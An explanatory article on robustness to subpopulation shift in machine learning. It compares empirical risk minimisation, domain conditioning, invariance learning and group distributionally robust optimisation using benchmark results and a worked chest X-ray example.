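# Domain conditioning, invariance learning and distributionally robust optimisation: three ways to make a predictor robust to subpopulation shift

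## What is subpopulation shift, and why does training for average accuracy fail under it?

Subpopulation shift occurs when the groups in a machine-learning model's data stay the same between training and use, but their proportions change. For example, a hospital network might train a diagnostic model mostly on scans from its largest site and then use it equally at every site. Researchers might train a land-use classifier mainly on satellite images of the Americas and then apply it to images of Africa. In both cases, groups that were rare in training become common in use, and a model with high average accuracy may perform poorly on them.

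In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the term to cover work on spurious correlations (associations that hold in the training data but not in every group), fairness between demographic groups, and class imbalance, where some labels are much rarer than others.

### The mixture definition

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, give a definition that later papers largely share. Each data point has an input $x$, a label $y$ and a domain $d$, meaning the source or condition it came from, such as a hospital or a continent. Each domain has its own fixed distribution $P_d$ over inputs and labels. Training and test data are two mixtures of these distributions:

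$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}P_d$$

The weights $q_d$ are the domains' shares and sum to one. Under subpopulation shift, the training and test weights differ, but every domain in the test mixture also has positive weight in training.

*Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) explicitly assumes that $P_d$, the joint distribution of inputs and labels within a group, stays fixed and that only the group's share may change. A hospital that buys a new scanner violates this assumption because the distribution of its images changes.

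Statisticians have two older models of shift, and in general neither fits, as *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) points out. Covariate shift lets the inputs change while $P(y\mid x)$ stays put. Label shift lets the label frequencies change while $P(x\mid y)$ stays put. In a mixture,

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{\sum_d q_d\,P_d(x)\,P_d(y\mid x)}{\sum_d q_d\,P_d(x)}$$

so changing the weights can change what an input implies about its label. If nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass and nearly all the camels on sand, a green background is good evidence of a cow. Add many camels on grass and it stops being good evidence, though no individual cow or camel picture has changed. (There are special cases. If all domains agree on $P_d(y\mid x)$, the shift reduces to covariate shift, and if the domains are simply the classes, it reduces to label shift.)

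In domain generalisation, unlike subpopulation shift, the test domains are absent from training. One task in *WILDS*, for example, is to find tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that contributed no training data. The distinction is not always sharp, and Koh and colleagues concede that a test domain might be present in training at a very low frequency. The terms also overlap. In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) use "subpopulation shift" for subclasses that the model has never met, such as Dalmatians in the test set when the training images of dogs show only poodles and terriers. They note that their method could also produce a milder shift with overlapping subclasses, but their benchmark tests the disjoint version, so its results measure domain generalisation.

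### Groups, risk and the average

An attribute is a property of an example other than its label, such as the background of a photograph. A group is a subset of the data on which performance is measured separately. Each group can be a domain, such as a continent in a satellite image dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead form one group for every combination of attribute and label, so two backgrounds and two kinds of bird make four groups. If the groups were based on background alone, a model that labels every bird pictured with water a "waterbird" could have tolerable accuracy on the water group while misclassifying every landbird in it.

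The risk of a predictor on a group, $R_g$, is its expected loss on that group's distribution. Standard training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

ERM weights every training example equally, so each group counts in proportion to its size, and ERM minimises an estimate of $\sum_g q_g^{\text{train}}R_g$.

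Suppose one group makes up 95% of the data and the model gets 97% of it right, while the other makes up 5% and the model gets 40% right. Average accuracy is 0.95 × 97 + 0.05 × 40, or about 94%. If the same model is used where the groups are equally common, its accuracy drops to 68.5%. Real datasets can be more lopsided. In Waterbirds, a bird-photograph dataset described below, the smallest group has 56 of 4,795 training images, so a model could get all 56 wrong and still score 98.8% on the training mixture.

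Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, turn this arithmetic into an identity. For any fixed predictor,

$$R^{\text{test}}-R^{\text{train}}=d_{\text{TV}}\times(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\times A$$

Here $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the two sets of weights (half the sum of their absolute differences), and $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the risks of the worst and best groups. $A$ lies between −1 and 1, and is positive when weight has moved towards the groups with higher risk and negative when it has moved away from them. In the example, $d_{\text{TV}}$ is 0.45, the gap in error rates is 0.57 and $A$ is 1. Their product is 0.2565, which matches the drop in accuracy from 94.15% to 68.5%.

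The identity also implies that subpopulation shift is harmless when all groups have the same risk, because changing their weights leaves the average risk unchanged. If the weight moves towards easy groups, accuracy goes up. Koh and colleagues found real shifts that did not appreciably reduce accuracy and left those datasets out of *WILDS*, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how often shifts hurt.

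Since the test weights are usually unknown, researchers mostly report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate. A weighted average can't be lower than the smallest value in it, so the model will be at least this accurate on any mixture of the same groups. Some papers also report adjusted accuracy, the unweighted average of the group accuracies, which equals accuracy on a test set with groups of equal size.

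### Two ways for ERM to fail

Crasto and Rolf (2025), in *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, distinguish two ways ERM can lead to unequal performance across groups.

ERM can underfit the features that predict well in rare domains. Suppose schools on one continent are recognisable from above by a sports field, and schools on another by an inner courtyard. If only a handful of training images come from the second continent, learning to recognise courtyards barely lowers the average loss, so the model may never learn to do so.

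ERM can also overfit to spurious features from common domains. Suppose schools in the common domain happen to stand next to large car parks. Using car parks to recognise schools lowers the training loss, so the model learns to do so, and then misclassifies images from places where schools have no car parks. This differs from the courtyard example, where the model failed to learn a feature it needed, so a remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

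How much of the blame belongs to imbalance as such? Kim and colleagues prove a result for a clean case. There are two groups, with labels equally balanced in both. An attribute always agrees with the label in group 1 and always disagrees with it in group 2. If group 1 has a share $\rho$ of the training data, with $\rho$ at least one half, the correlation between attribute and label is $2\rho-1$. Let $f_\rho$ be the predictor that minimises $\rho R_1+(1-\rho)R_2$. Then the gap $R_2(f_\rho)-R_1(f_\rho)$ never shrinks as $\rho$ grows. The proof is short. Take two shares $\rho_1<\rho_2$. Each predictor is at least as good as the other on its own mixture, which gives two inequalities, and adding them leaves

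$$(\rho_2-\rho_1)\,[R_1(f_{\rho_2})-R_2(f_{\rho_2})]\;\le\;(\rho_2-\rho_1)\,[R_1(f_{\rho_1})-R_2(f_{\rho_1})]$$

Dividing by $\rho_2-\rho_1$ and swapping signs gives the claim.

"Never shrinks" includes staying the same. If one available predictor is best for both groups, it minimises the average loss on every mixture of the two, and ERM with unlimited data finds it whether group 2 is half the data or a thousandth. Imbalance does damage when the groups have different best predictors, or when the rare group has too few examples to learn from. *ProME* (2026) similarly identifies the danger as a rare group whose correlations differ from the majority's.

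Pan and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion by varying the training data. They model features as Gaussian, work out the best linear classifier for each of 49³ training mixtures of four groups, and evaluate each classifier on balanced data. Perfectly balanced training gives an adjusted accuracy of 0.921. A tenth of the mixtures reach 0.918 or better, and some of those are substantially imbalanced. The model is idealised, with one core attribute and one other attribute that are equally easy to detect, so the exact figures won't carry over to photographs. But the result suggests that some imbalanced training sets can work almost as well as a balanced one.

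A simulation by Kim and colleagues shows the mechanism in TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables. TabPFN classifies a new row by assigning weights to labelled training rows and adding up the weights for each label. Two majority groups each made up 45% of the training rows, and two minority groups each made up 5%. When the four groups were equally common at test time, mean accuracy was about 66% and worst-group accuracy about 31%. The median majority row had 0.97 of its weight on training rows from its own group, compared with 0.23 for the median minority row, so other groups' labels largely decided the minority row's prediction. The model seems to show both of Crasto and Rolf's failures, underusing its data on the rare group and relying instead on patterns from the common ones.

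The word "underfit" can mislead here, because large neural networks can memorise their training data, including the rare groups. The ERM models that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds classified every training image correctly, but their test accuracy was only 60.0% on the worst group, against 97.3% on average. In such a network, the underfitting concerns features that carry over to new examples, and it can't be detected from the training loss.

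### Four basic shifts

"The proportions changed" covers a good many situations, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, offer a way to sort them. They treat an input as the product of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which bear on the label in the same way everywhere, and attributes $a$, which may not. Bayes' theorem then splits the ideal prediction into three factors:

$$P(y\mid x)=\underbrace{\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{core}}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{attribute}}\cdot\underbrace{P(y)}_{\text{class}}$$

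The core term measures how strongly the core features indicate the label, and Yang and colleagues assume it stays the same between training and test. Bias enters through the other two terms. The attribute term measures how much more likely the attribute is given this label than in general, and the class term is the label's overall frequency.

The Waterbirds dataset shows the size of the effect. In its training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of landbirds on land, and about 23% of the birds are waterbirds. If a photograph is so blurred that the bird itself reveals nothing, the published group sizes give an attribute term for "waterbird" of about 3.7 on a water background and 0.07 on land. The probability of a waterbird is then about 85% on water and under 2% on land, so a model that follows the background is answering correctly for its training mixture. In the test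 set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the attribute term is 1 and the background gives no information about the label. In principle, a sharp photograph would remove the problem, because the background adds nothing once the core features settle the label. In practice, much depends on how well the network has learned to extract those features.

Distortions of these terms give the four basic shifts.

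A *spurious correlation* is a link between an attribute and a label that holds in training but not at test time. Yang and colleagues' benchmark includes Waterbirds and a chest X-ray set in which 90% of pneumonia patients come from a Boston hospital's collection and 90% of healthy patients from Stanford's. A network can score well on the X-ray set by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from.

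*Attribute imbalance* means that some attribute values are much rarer than others in training, with no bias in the labels. The model is then less confident on examples with the rare values. Yang and colleagues give the example of MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, only about 7% of which contain a negation word.

*Class imbalance* acts through the class term and pushes predictions towards common labels. In one set of hospital notes used to predict whether a patient will die, about 90% of the records have the more common outcome.

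In *attribute generalisation*, some attribute values are missing from training and appear only at test time. Living17, one of the *BREEDS* tasks, is an example. By the definitions of Koh and colleagues this is domain generalisation, since the missing values have zero weight in training. It is the shift on which Yang and colleagues found no progress over ERM.

Real datasets mix these types of shift, and Waterbirds has the first three at once. How to classify a dataset is also sometimes debatable. Sagawa and colleagues chose MultiNLI as a case of spurious correlation, because negation words are correlated with the contradiction label, while Yang and colleagues classify it as attribute imbalance alone. Cramér's V, a measure of association where 1 is a perfect correlation, is 0.87 for Waterbirds, 0.31 for CelebA and 0.25 for MultiNLI, yet CelebA counts as a spurious-correlation dataset. The line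 between the two categories is thin, so a claim that some method "works for spurious correlations but not for attribute imbalance" depends partly on where one draws it.

### The datasets that recur

Much of the evidence on robustness to subpopulation shift comes from five datasets. Sagawa and colleagues set up the groups for the first three in the table, and the last two are from *WILDS*.

| Dataset | Task | Groups | Size |
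|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird, from a photograph | Bird type × background (4) | 4,795 training images; smallest group 56 (waterbirds on land) |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair, from a celebrity's face | Hair colour × gender (4) | 162,770 training images; smallest group 1,387 (blond men) |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral to another | Relation × presence of a negation word (6) | 206,175 training pairs; smallest group 1,521 (entailment with negation) |
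| FMoW | One of 62 building or land-use types, from a satellite image | World region (5) | 523,846 images in all |
| PovertyMap | An index of household assets, from a satellite image | Urban or rural | 19,669 images in all |

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto oceans, lakes and forests from another, so they could create as many rare combinations as they needed. They balanced the backgrounds in both the test set and the validation set (the data for tuning a method). They say tuning would be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data, which is what a practitioner would normally have. CelebA and MultiNLI use existing images and text, with skews that nobody designed.

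The satellite datasets are closer to real use but are less clean tests of subpopulation shift. FMoW (Functional Map of the World) has far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas, and Koh and colleagues report an accuracy of 32.8% in Africa against 55.3% in the Americas. Its training images date from before 2013, and its test images show the same regions in 2016 or later. PovertyMap tests on countries that are absent from training, and its score is the lower of the urban and rural correlations between predicted and surveyed wealth. Koh and colleagues call both datasets hybrids of subpopulation shift and domain generalisation. Crasto and Rolf treat them as subpopulation shift, with continents as the domains in FMoW and urban and rural areas as the domains in PovertyMap. When a method raises the worst-group score on either dataset, the score alone doesn't show whether the method copes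 better with the changed proportions or with the new years and countries.

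## How do the three families differ?

Crasto and Rolf sort many of the existing methods by which of ERM's two failures they address. If a model neglects features that predict well in a rare domain, domain conditioning gives it the domain as an extra input, so that it can learn a different rule for each domain. If it relies on a spurious correlation, invariance learning restricts it to features that bear on the label in the same way in every domain. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the average risk in the training objective with the risk on an estimated worst-case distribution, and does not directly target either failure.

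One line of mathematics is enough to state each:

$$\text{Domain conditioning:}\quad \hat y=f(x,d)$$

$$\text{Invariance learning:}\quad P_d(y\mid\Phi(x))\ \text{is the same for every } d$$

$$\text{Group DRO:}\quad \min_\theta\,\max_g\,R_g(\theta)$$

A conditioned predictor has one more argument but can still learn by ordinary ERM. In the invariance condition, the representation $\Phi$ is a function that turns the input into features, and each value of those features must imply the same label probabilities in every domain. A representation that discards everything satisfies this trivially, so invariance methods minimise risk among the predictors that meet the condition.

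Group DRO is the most important form of DRO for subpopulation shift. Its uncertainty set (the test distributions it guards against) contains every mixture of the known groups. The worst mixture is the worst group on its own, so the objective can be written as a maximum over groups.

The division into three families is for convenience, and some methods belong to two of them. But methods from different families can give very different results on the same data, as a small example shows.

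### A worked example

Suppose a model must decide from a chest X-ray whether a patient is ill, and half the patients are. Each X-ray can show two clues: a shadow on the lung, and a marker that hospital staff put on some X-rays. A clue matches the label if it is present for an ill patient or absent for a healthy one. The shadow matches 75% of the time at every hospital, while the marker's match rate depends on local habits. Each rate is the same for ill and healthy patients, and within a hospital the two clues are independent given the label. Data are unlimited, and we measure success by accuracy (equivalently, by 0-1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise).

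Under these assumptions, a clue with match rate $m$ multiplies the odds of the label it points to by $m/(1-m)$. When the clues point to different labels, the label with the larger factor is more likely, so the most accurate rule is to follow the stronger clue. The rule's accuracy equals that clue's match rate. A clue that matches less than half the time is also useful, because reversing it gives a match rate of $1-m$.

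### When the marker reverses

The marker matches the diagnosis 90% of the time at hospital A but only 20% at hospital B, because staff at B mostly mark the films of healthy patients. Hospital A supplies 90% of the training data.

*ERM* trains on the pooled data, where the marker matches 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83% of the time. That gives odds of about 4.9 to 1, against 3 to 1 for the shadow, so ERM follows the marker. Its accuracy is 90% at A and 20% at B.

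*Invariance* rules out the marker, because a marked film suggests illness at A and health at B. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) study a model of this form in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* and find only two invariant predictors, one that uses only the stable clue and one that ignores the input. The stable clue here is the shadow, and following it scores 75% at both hospitals.

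*Group DRO*, with the hospitals as groups, reaches the same rule by another route. In an equal mix of A and B the marker matches 55% of the time, so the best achievable accuracy on that mix is the shadow's 75%. No predictor can then exceed 75% at both hospitals, and following the shadow gets exactly 75% at each. (ERM would also choose the shadow if A's share of the training data lay anywhere between about 7% and 79%, so the rebalancing needn't be precise.)

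*Domain conditioning* follows the marker at hospital A and predicts the opposite of what it suggests at hospital B, scoring 90% at A and 80% at B. It beats the other methods on both the worst group and the average. The marker misleads only a predictor that doesn't know which hospital the data comes from. Invariance learning and group DRO both ignore the marker for safety, which lowers their accuracy.

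Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Reliability*, prove that much the same pattern holds for linear classifiers with two contexts. Invariance and worst-case training both keep only the stable feature, while a separate classifier for each context does better. They also show that separate classifiers have a drawback when data is limited. The classifier for the rare context learns only from that context's examples, and its error bound is worse than that of their own method, which shares features between contexts, by a factor of order one over the square root of the rare context's share.

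The conditioned predictor's lead also depends on getting the hospital right. Suppose it mistakes a fraction $\varepsilon$ of B's cases for A's, regardless of what the films show. On those cases it follows the marker in the wrong direction and is right only 20% of the time. Its accuracy at B is

$$0.8(1-\varepsilon)+0.2\,\varepsilon=0.8-0.6\,\varepsilon$$

which falls to 75% when $\varepsilon$ is one twelfth, or about 8.3%. Beyond that, the shadow alone does better at B. There is more room at A, where the same calculation gives 18.75%.

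### When the marker only weakens

If the marker instead matches 90% of the time at A and 80% at B, with everything else unchanged, it is the stronger clue at both hospitals, so ERM and the conditioned predictor both follow it. Group DRO does too, because no predictor can score above 80% at B. All three score 90% at A and 80% at B.

Knowing the hospital still helps a little here, because a conditioned predictor can attach the right confidence to each answer. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, prove that knowing the domain improves prediction whenever it provides information about the label that the input does not. Their result applies to cross-entropy, a loss that scores probabilities. Accuracy improves only if the extra information changes the answer, which it never does in this case.

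The invariant predictor again scores 75% at both hospitals. It excludes the marker because the marker's meaning differs slightly between A and B. This lowers its score by 15 points at A and 5 at B, with no compensating gain on any mixture of the two hospitals.

At a new hospital where the marker matches only 10% of the time, the invariant predictor keeps its 75% accuracy, while ERM and group DRO fall to 10%. The conditioned predictor also falls to 10%, because it has no rule for the new hospital and both of the rules it has follow the marker. Kamath and colleagues use the same rates in a simplified version of the Coloured MNIST experiment, which *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) used to test the method of the same name (IRM).

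Whether this counts in favour of invariance depends on the problem. Robust optimisation assumes that the test distribution is a mixture of the training distributions. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) object that this is often false, but under subpopulation shift the assumption holds by definition. The new hospital lies outside every mixture of A and B, so that example is a case of domain generalisation.

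Arjovsky and colleagues require one classifier, applied to the features, to be optimal in every domain. The strength of this condition depends on the loss. With squared error or cross-entropy, it amounts to requiring the same expected label for the same features in every domain. With 0-1 loss it is weaker, and the marker would satisfy it, because "follow the marker" is the most accurate rule at both A and B. The invariant predictor keeps its 75% only because the condition compares label probabilities and not just the most likely label.

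### The choice of groups

Group DRO drops the marker when it reverses but keeps it when it only weakens. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, minimising the worst domain's risk leads to a stationary point of some weighted sum of the domain risks. Group DRO therefore behaves like ERM on a reweighted training set, and it drops the marker only if some reweighting makes the shadow the better clue. An equal mix of the two hospitals does this when the marker reverses. If the marker only weakens, its match rate lies between 80% and 90% in every mix, so no reweighting makes the shadow the better clue.

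Group DRO's result depends on how the groups are defined. Suppose they are the four combinations of marker and label, like the background-and-bird groups that Sagawa and colleagues use for Waterbirds. Giving the four groups equal weight makes the marker uninformative, so group DRO predicts from the shadow in both cases, which is the invariant answer. It then scores 75% at the new hospital as well, because that hospital's patients are another mixture of the same four groups.

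| Predictor | Marker reverses: A / B | Marker weakens: A / B | Marker weakens: new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90 / 20 | 90 / 80 | 10 |
| Invariant | 75 / 75 | 75 / 75 | 75 |
| Group DRO, hospitals as groups | 75 / 75 | 90 / 80 | 10 |
| Group DRO, marker × label as groups | 75 / 75 | 75 / 75 | 75 |
| Domain-conditioned | 90 / 80 | 90 / 80 | 10 |

Ghosal and colleagues found a similar sensitivity on images. They blurred and cropped the birds in about 5% of Waterbirds photographs, so that the background became useful evidence in those pictures, and measured the worst group separately for clear and corrupted birds. Group DRO scored 60% with the usual four groups, below ERM's 67%, and 73% with groups that also recorded whether the bird was corrupted.

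### What each family needs to know

| Method | Needed for every training example | Needed at test time |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | Input and label | Input |
| Domain conditioning | Input, label and domain | Input, plus the domain or something from which to estimate it |
| Invariance learning | Input, label and domain, with the spurious relation differing between domains | Input |
| Group DRO | Input, label and group | Input |

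These are the requirements of the standard versions; some variants need less. Koh and colleagues note that whether the domain is available at test time depends on the application. Hospital staff know which hospital they are in, but the operators of a website that filters toxic comments may not know which demographic group a comment concerns.

If the domain is unknown, a conditioned predictor has to estimate it. Crasto and Rolf use geographic coordinates, so their models need domain labels only in training. Gupta and colleagues use other unlabelled inputs from the same domain. A model can also guess the domain from the input itself, which may make the right rule easier to learn from limited data. But $f(x,\hat d(x))$ is still a function of $x$ alone, so with unlimited data it can't beat the best unconditioned predictor on the training mixture.

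Invariance learning needs nothing extra at test time, but it makes a stronger assumption. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, point out that it requires the domain to have no direct effect on the label. If two hospitals use different diagnostic criteria, the same lungs can receive different diagnoses, and in general no representation of the X-ray satisfies the invariance condition.

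Group DRO can use groups that are defined partly by the label, but domain conditioning can't. In Waterbirds, for example, each group specifies the kind of bird, which is the label. A predictor with the group as an input could reach zero training loss by copying the label from it and ignoring the photograph. At test time the group would be unknown, and estimating it would include estimating the label. Group DRO avoids this problem because it uses groups only in training, to weight each example's loss, and never gives them to the model as input.

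Label-defined groups don't work as domains for invariance learning either. Every such group contains a single label, so the group is irrelevant to predicting the label from the features only if the features determine the label with certainty. A designer can instead condition on the attribute alone, which in Waterbirds is the background, but this adds little there because the photograph already shows the background.

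### Other sortings, and methods that cross the lines

Ghosal and colleagues divide earlier work into invariance, robust optimisation and targeted data collection. They omit conditioning because they see the use of context as what earlier methods lacked. Crasto and Rolf omit data collection because it changes the training set rather than the learning method. Data collection can still make a predictor robust. In the reversing example, adding films from B until A's share drops below 79% makes plain ERM select the shadow.

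In their work on domain generalisation, Gupta and colleagues contrast invariance with "marginal transfer", a form of conditioning that gives the predictor a summary of unlabelled inputs from the test domain instead of a domain label. Slavutsky and Blei's approach fits none of the three families well. It models each domain's effect on the label during training, then averages over the possible effects when predicting for a new domain.

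Ahuja and colleagues distinguish invariance from domain adaptation, which looks for features whose distribution, $P_d(\Phi(x))$, is the same in every domain. Crasto and Rolf put both kinds of method in the invariance family, but the X-ray example shows how much they can differ. Half the patients at every hospital are ill, so half the films carry a marker, whatever the hospital's match rate. A feature that uses only the marker therefore has the same distribution at every hospital. When the marker's link to illness reverses at B, a method that required only equal distributions would select this feature for its 83% pooled accuracy and score 20% at B, as ERM does.

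Crasto and Rolf themselves place two methods in both the conditioning and the invariance families. One, from *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023), randomises spurious features in training examples while keeping useful features that vary by domain. For wildlife photographs, it pastes each animal onto backgrounds from other cameras that have recorded the same species. This changes the incidental scenery but roughly preserves the habitat, which helps to identify the animal.

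The other method is LISA, which Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*. It blends pairs of training examples and their labels, choosing pairs that share a label but not a domain, or a domain but not a label. Neither method gives the final model the domain as an input, so neither has the form $f(x,d)$. The argument for counting them as conditioning is that they aim to keep domain-specific evidence. This argument is weaker for LISA, because Yao and colleagues present it as a way to learn invariant predictors.

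Other methods connect DRO with invariance. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) describes how anchor regression and DRIG use differences between training domains to learn the directions in which the data may shift. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) extends group DRO beyond mixtures by allowing negative weights. In the weakening example, a weight of −0.5 on A and 1.5 on B lowers the marker's match rate to 75%, the same as the shadow's, and any more extreme weighting makes the shadow the better choice. If the weights can be arbitrarily negative, the method requires equal risk in every domain. That is a drawback when one domain is inherently noisier than another, because the model may have to predict badly in the easy domain to match its risk in the hard one.

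Invariance and conditioning can also work in sequence. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) uses predictions from stable features as provisional labels in the test domain, and learns from them how to use the unstable features there. In the X-ray example, suppose a hospital provides plenty of unlabelled films. If the marker matches the label at rate $m$, it agrees with the shadow at rate

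$$0.75\,m+0.25\,(1-m)=0.25+0.5\,m$$

At B in the reversing case, the two clues agree on 35% of films, which gives $m$ = 20%, so the predictor should read the marker backwards. At the new hospital they agree on 30%, so $m$ is 10%, and reading the marker backwards gives 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for the invariant predictor. The calculation requires no labels from the new hospital and no prior record of it, but the shadow must be equally reliable there and the clues must be independent given the label.

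## How can a predictor use the domain label, and when does that help?

Domain conditioning methods differ in how much of the network the domain can change. The domain label may shift a few numbers inside a network that all domains share, or it may select a separate network for each domain. Letting the domain change more of the network makes it possible to represent larger differences between domains, but it also splits the training data into smaller portions, which is a particular problem for rare domains because they have the least data.

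### Four mechanisms

The simplest mechanism appends a code for the domain to the input. Write the domain as a vector $d$ with a one in the domain's own position and zeros elsewhere. A linear layer that receives both then computes

$$W_x x+W_d d+b$$

The product $W_d d$ is the domain's column of $W_d$, so each domain adds its own constant while the weights on $x$ stay the same. A one-layer classifier can therefore make a label more likely throughout a domain, but it can't change what a feature implies. For example, it can't treat the X-ray marker as evidence for a label at one hospital and against it at another. A deeper network can, because its later layers combine the domain's code with the features nonlinearly, but it has to learn to do so from the data.

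Feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM, builds the stronger kind of dependence in. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, proposed it for answering questions about images. For each feature $F_c$ inside the network (in an image network, a whole map of activations), a FiLM layer computes

$$\text{FiLM}(F_c\mid z)=\gamma_c(z)\,F_c+\beta_c(z)$$

Here $z$ is the conditioning information, and $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$ are learned functions of it. A large $\gamma_c$ amplifies the feature, zero switches it off, and a negative value reverses its sign. Each feature map needs only two numbers, whatever the image's resolution. As Perez and colleagues point out, appending $z$ to a layer's input is equivalent to FiLM with $\gamma_c$ fixed at 1.

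In their experiments, $z$ encoded a question, such as how many purple objects a scene contained. On CLEVR, a dataset of questions about synthetic scenes, the model's error rate was 2.3%, about half the 4.5% of the best earlier method without extra supervision. Scaling and shifting can therefore make a network perform quite different tasks, although a question carries far more information than a domain label such as the name of a hospital.

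A predictor can go further and use a separate output head for each domain. All domains share a feature extractor $e$, and each domain $d$ has its own final layer $h^{(d)}$, so the prediction is $h^{(d)}(e(x))$. This lets each domain weight the shared features differently. However, each head is trained only on examples from its own domain, so the head for a rare domain has little training data.

In a mixture of experts, a gate decides how much each of several subnetworks contributes:

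$$f(x)=\sum_i G_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

The $E_i$ are the experts and the $G_i$ are the gate's weights. If the gate always picks the expert of the known domain, the mixture reduces to one model per domain. Usually the gate receives only the input and must learn which experts are relevant. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2022) replaces the feed-forward layers of a vision transformer with experts and keeps only the few largest gate weights for each input. *HMOE* (2022) interprets a gate weight as the probability that the input comes from a particular domain, so a designer can tie some experts to labelled domains and let the rest learn without labels.

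Experts can also share parts. *Domain Generalization for Person Re-identification* (2025), a survey of methods for recognising the same person across cameras, contrasts two designs. RaMoE trains one expert for each source domain and weights their outputs by comparing an image's features with those typical of each domain. Other methods use shared blocks, which allow what is learned in one domain to be used in others and require fewer resources. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) combines experts with invariances that hold in only some of the domains. As the titles suggest, researchers have developed these mixtures mostly for domains absent from training.

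### Domain conditional predictors

Monteiro, Gibert and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Conditional Predictors for Domain Adaptation*, built a full method around FiLM. It has two networks. The domain network looks at an image and predicts which domain it came from, and one of its inner layers supplies a vector $z$. The task network looks at the same image and predicts the label, with FiLM layers that use $z$ to scale and shift its features. Both networks train together on the loss

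$$\mathcal L=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{domain}}+\eta\,\Omega$$

The first two terms are the cross-entropy losses for the label and the domain. The last is a penalty on the FiLM layers:

$$\Omega=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{MSE}\big(u_k,\ \text{FiLM}_k(u_k,z)\big)$$

where $u_k$ is the input to the $k$th of $K$ FiLM layers and MSE is the mean squared difference. A FiLM layer that changes nothing has zero penalty, so the term pulls the model towards an ordinary unconditioned network. Monteiro and colleagues introduced it because the FiLM layers overfitted. Their search usually settled on a tiny $\eta$, around $10^{-9}$ or $10^{-10}$, but they report that some penalty consistently helped.

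This design needs domain labels during training but not at test time, because the domain network computes $z$ from the image. Unlike adversarial invariance methods, it also doesn't train a feature extractor to make a domain classifier fail, a process that can be unstable.

Their first test used MNIST handwritten digits in four artificial domains (flipped, colour-switched, blurred and rotated). On new images from these domains, the conditional predictor scored 96.0%, ERM 95.0% and an adversarial invariance method 89.2%. On unaltered digits, which none of the models had trained on, the scores were 93.7%, 92.5% and 88.5%. Another variant received the true domain label through a learned code instead of estimating $z$ from the image. It scored 92.6% on the training domains, below ERM. Perhaps the label added little because the image already shows whether a digit is blurred or flipped.

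The larger tests used PACS, which has seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and DomainNet, which has 345 kinds in six styles. Each run left one style out of training. The table shows accuracy averaged over the choices of left-out style.

| Model | PACS: training styles | PACS: left-out style | DomainNet: training styles | DomainNet: left-out style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
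| ERM | 95.0 | 83.1 | 61.5 | 37.4 |
| ERM, double width | 95.4 | 83.5 | 62.5 | 37.9 |
| ERM, deeper | 95.0 | 84.0 | 62.3 | 38.7 |
| Adversarial invariance | 91.9 | 80.2 | – | – |
| IRM | 94.4 | 82.8 | – | – |
| Domain conditional | 95.5 | 85.2 | 66.2 | 42.1 |
| Same, no domain loss | – | 85.3 | – | 42.0 |

The columns for the training styles match subpopulation shift more closely. In those columns, the conditional predictor gained half a point on PACS, where there was little room to improve, and almost five points on DomainNet. Monteiro and colleagues didn't measure accuracy on the worst style or vary the mixture of styles, so the result applies only to average accuracy. The scores on the left-out styles are also inflated, because they come from the point in training that did best on the test style. When the researchers chose that point by validation accuracy on the training styles instead,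 the conditional predictor's average fell from 85.2% to 80.9% on PACS, but only from 42.1% to 41.3% on DomainNet.

### Where does the gain come from?

For the last row of the table, Monteiro and colleagues removed the domain loss by setting $\lambda$ to zero, so the second network was no longer explicitly trained to represent the domain. Accuracy barely changed. They suggest that the second network may learn about the domain even without this loss, or that the gain may come from the architecture and have nothing to do with domains.

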